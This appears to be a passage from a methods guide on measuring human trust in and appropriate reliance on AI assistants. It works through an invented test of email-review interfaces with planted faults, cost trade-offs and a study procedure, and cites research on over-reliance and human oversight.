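In this invented example, the company wants an interface for reviewing the customer emails its assistant drafts. It tests two designs with the same 200 drafts, 40 of which contain a planted fault such as a wrong price. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, use interface A, and the rest use interface B. The table shows the typical result for 200 drafts.

| Result | Interface A | Interface B |
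|---|---|---|
| Mean trust in the assistant (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Good drafts approved, of 160 | 155 | 144 |
| Faults caught, of 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 70% |
| False rejection rate | 3.1% | 10% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all drafts that reviewers handle correctly:

A: (155 + 12) / 200 = 83.5%

B: (144 + 28) / 200 = 86%

A scores higher on trust and B scores higher on accuracy, but accuracy greatly understates the difference between them, because a reviewer who approved every draft without reading it would reach 80%. The two differ mainly in the errors reviewers make. With A, reviewers miss 28 faults and reject 5 good drafts, while with B they miss 12 faults and reject 16 good drafts.

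B prevents 16 missed faults but causes 11 extra rejections of good drafts, so whether it is the better choice depends on what each mistake costs. If rewriting a good draft costs €10, B is cheaper whenever a missed fault costs more than 11 × €10 / 16, or about €7. If each missed fault is a typo that costs the company €5, A is slightly cheaper (€190 against €220). If each is a wrong price that costs €50, B is cheaper (€760 against €1,450). If B also takes an extra minute per draft, at €30 an hour, the break-even point rises to about €13.

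*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies the same idea more generally. It judges reliance by the payoff of people's decisions instead of by how often they accept advice, and uses this approach to re-analyse the Lai and Tan experiment mentioned earlier.

The share of planted faults also affects the comparison. Suppose only 2% of real drafts are faulty and the catch and false rejection rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 drafts, A would miss 14 faults and reject about 31 good drafts, while B would miss 6 and reject 98. A would then be more accurate than B, at about 95.5% against 89.6%, but approving every draft would beat both at 98%. B is still the better choice if a missed fault costs more than about €84. The catch rates may well change, though. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described checking an AI's work at first and stopping once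 it seemed to be doing a good job.

The company should also estimate the uncertainty in these figures. If each figure came from 200 independent decisions, the 95% interval for the difference in catch rates would run from about 20 to 60 percentage points. The interval for the difference in overall accuracy would run from about −5 to 10 points, so the test would not show which interface is more accurate. Decisions by the same reviewer are not independent, so the company needs many reviewers as well as many drafts.

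B's lower trust score is not necessarily a defect, because an interface that makes faults easier to see gives people reasons to trust the assistant less. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* shows that visible errors can lower ratings even when the outcome is good. Its 157 participants planned a course schedule with a human adviser, and every final schedule was correct. Participants who had seen the adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less, even though the mistake was corrected, and they gave no extra trust to an AI that had caught it.

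### Running the study

1. **State the claim.** "B is better" is too vague to test. "Reviewers catch at least 20 percentage points more faults with B than with A, and reject at most 10 percentage points more good drafts" tells the company what to measure and what result would prove it wrong. It should write this down before collecting data, together with the cost of each kind of mistake.

2. **Choose the construct.** If the claim concerns catching faults, the main outcome is behaviour and a trust score is secondary. If it concerns trust, the company needs items about this assistant and, on the Jian scale, separate trust and distrust scores. It should also settle on one name: Warren and colleagues call the answers in their fact-checking study trust, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls the same answers "subjective reliance".

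3. **Plant known errors.** Without them, nobody knows which approvals were mistakes. The errors should resemble the system's real ones, include some that are hard to spot, and appear in random positions. They should also be independent of who takes part. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), only participants who joined later saw erroneous answers, so a difference between those with and without errors could also be a difference between early and late volunteers. Planted faults must never reach a customer, and participants should learn about them afterwards, as the dermatologists did.

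4. **Measure behaviour and attitude separately.** Choudhury and colleagues asked for the decision to accept or reject before the trust questions, so that thinking about trust would not influence it, and gave feedback only after both. The conditions should match the real job, and the earlier checklist covers the questionnaire itself.

5. **Analyse each, and keep right and wrong outputs apart.** The company should report the catch rate and the false rejection rate next to the trust scores, with the spread between reviewers. It can then ask whether people with higher trust approve more good drafts, more faulty drafts or more of both. One correlation between trust and approval would mix these together.

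6. **Limit the conclusion.** A result holds for these reviewers, these faults and this assistant. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 of the 22 used lay participants and 7 simulated the AI, so their results may not carry over to professionals who use a real one.

Evaluators should test the effects of pressure separately. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge with an AI's help whether hotel reviews were genuine. They earned $0.50 for each correct decision. When they had to decide within 30 seconds to earn it, both reliance rates dropped significantly among people who saw written explanations. They took only 20 seconds on average, so they seem to have rushed more than they had to. An interface that works well in a test without pressure may do worse when its users are under pressure.

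This procedure assumes that each output is right or wrong, which is often untrue of an AI assistant's answers. A wrong price in an email is a clear fault, but a dull opening sentence is a matter of taste. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Raees and Papangelis found that measures of appropriate reliance come almost entirely from tasks with fixed answers and that researchers have hardly explored alternatives for generative AI. For now, a company can plant errors in the checkable parts of an answer, such as dates, sums and sources, but should not claim to have measured appropriate reliance on the rest.

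Records of real conversations can add evidence of behaviour on a much larger scale. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify how people replied to 368,644 answers from AI assistants that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases. That figure can't show whether users relied on the answers appropriately, since nobody checked which answers were right. The records also miss users who looked something up elsewhere without saying so, and Biswas and Lin stress that their labels describe visible acts and not private trust.

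### What a questionnaire can support

The table assumes a sound questionnaire and, for comparisons, random assignment.

| Claim | Is a questionnaire enough? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see explanations report more trust | Yes | Nothing |
| Reviewers find interface B more tiring | Yes | Nothing |
| Staff say they would use the assistant | Yes | Nothing, as long as the claim is about what they say |
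| People who trust the assistant more check it less | With behavioural data | Records of checking |
| Users trust right answers more than wrong ones | With behavioural data | A rating for each answer, known errors, and decisions if the claim extends to reliance |
| Explanations improve appropriate reliance | No | Decisions on right and wrong advice |
| Reviewers catch most faults | No | Planted faults |
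| The assistant is accurate or safe | No | Tests of the assistant itself |
| Employees can stop double-checking | No | The assistant's error rate and the cost of its errors |

Legal rules can call for evidence that a questionnaire cannot provide. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output and can decide to override it. The article does not specify a test or a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. A provider could use a questionnaire to show that reviewers know about this tendency, but would need a study that uses output with known errors to show that they can resist it.

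For some questions, though, the user's own report is the best or only evidence. Before launch, a company cannot observe use, so it has to ask staff whether they would adopt interface B. The answer matters even if B performs better, because a catch rate of 70% does not help if reviewers find ways to avoid the interface.

Performance measures can also miss distress, since a person who reviews disturbing outputs all day may stay fast and accurate while she suffers. Sensors can't replace asking her how she feels. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze and heart activity, but they caution that the same signal can reflect different mental states, and a faster pulse could mean effort as easily as distress.

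Researchers also need to ask people why they ignored an alert, because a log doesn't distinguish a reviewer who never noticed it from one who judged it a false alarm or had no time. The twelve people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about skipped checks mentioned time pressure, low stakes and the AI's earlier successes, and each reason calls for a different remedy. By contrast, one participant in the study by Warren and colleagues said of looking at the evidence, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students and an agent that can send emails and run commands, examines whether users' dissatisfaction comes from the agent's errors or from its going beyond what they had authorised. Only the user can say whether she wanted an email sent, even if the email itself contains no errors.

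Such reports are also limited, because people can't explain a lapse they didn't notice. One interviewee said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Reviewers are more likely to give a useful answer if they are asked about a specific alert soon after passing over it, with the log at hand, than if they are asked at the end of the month why people ignore alerts.
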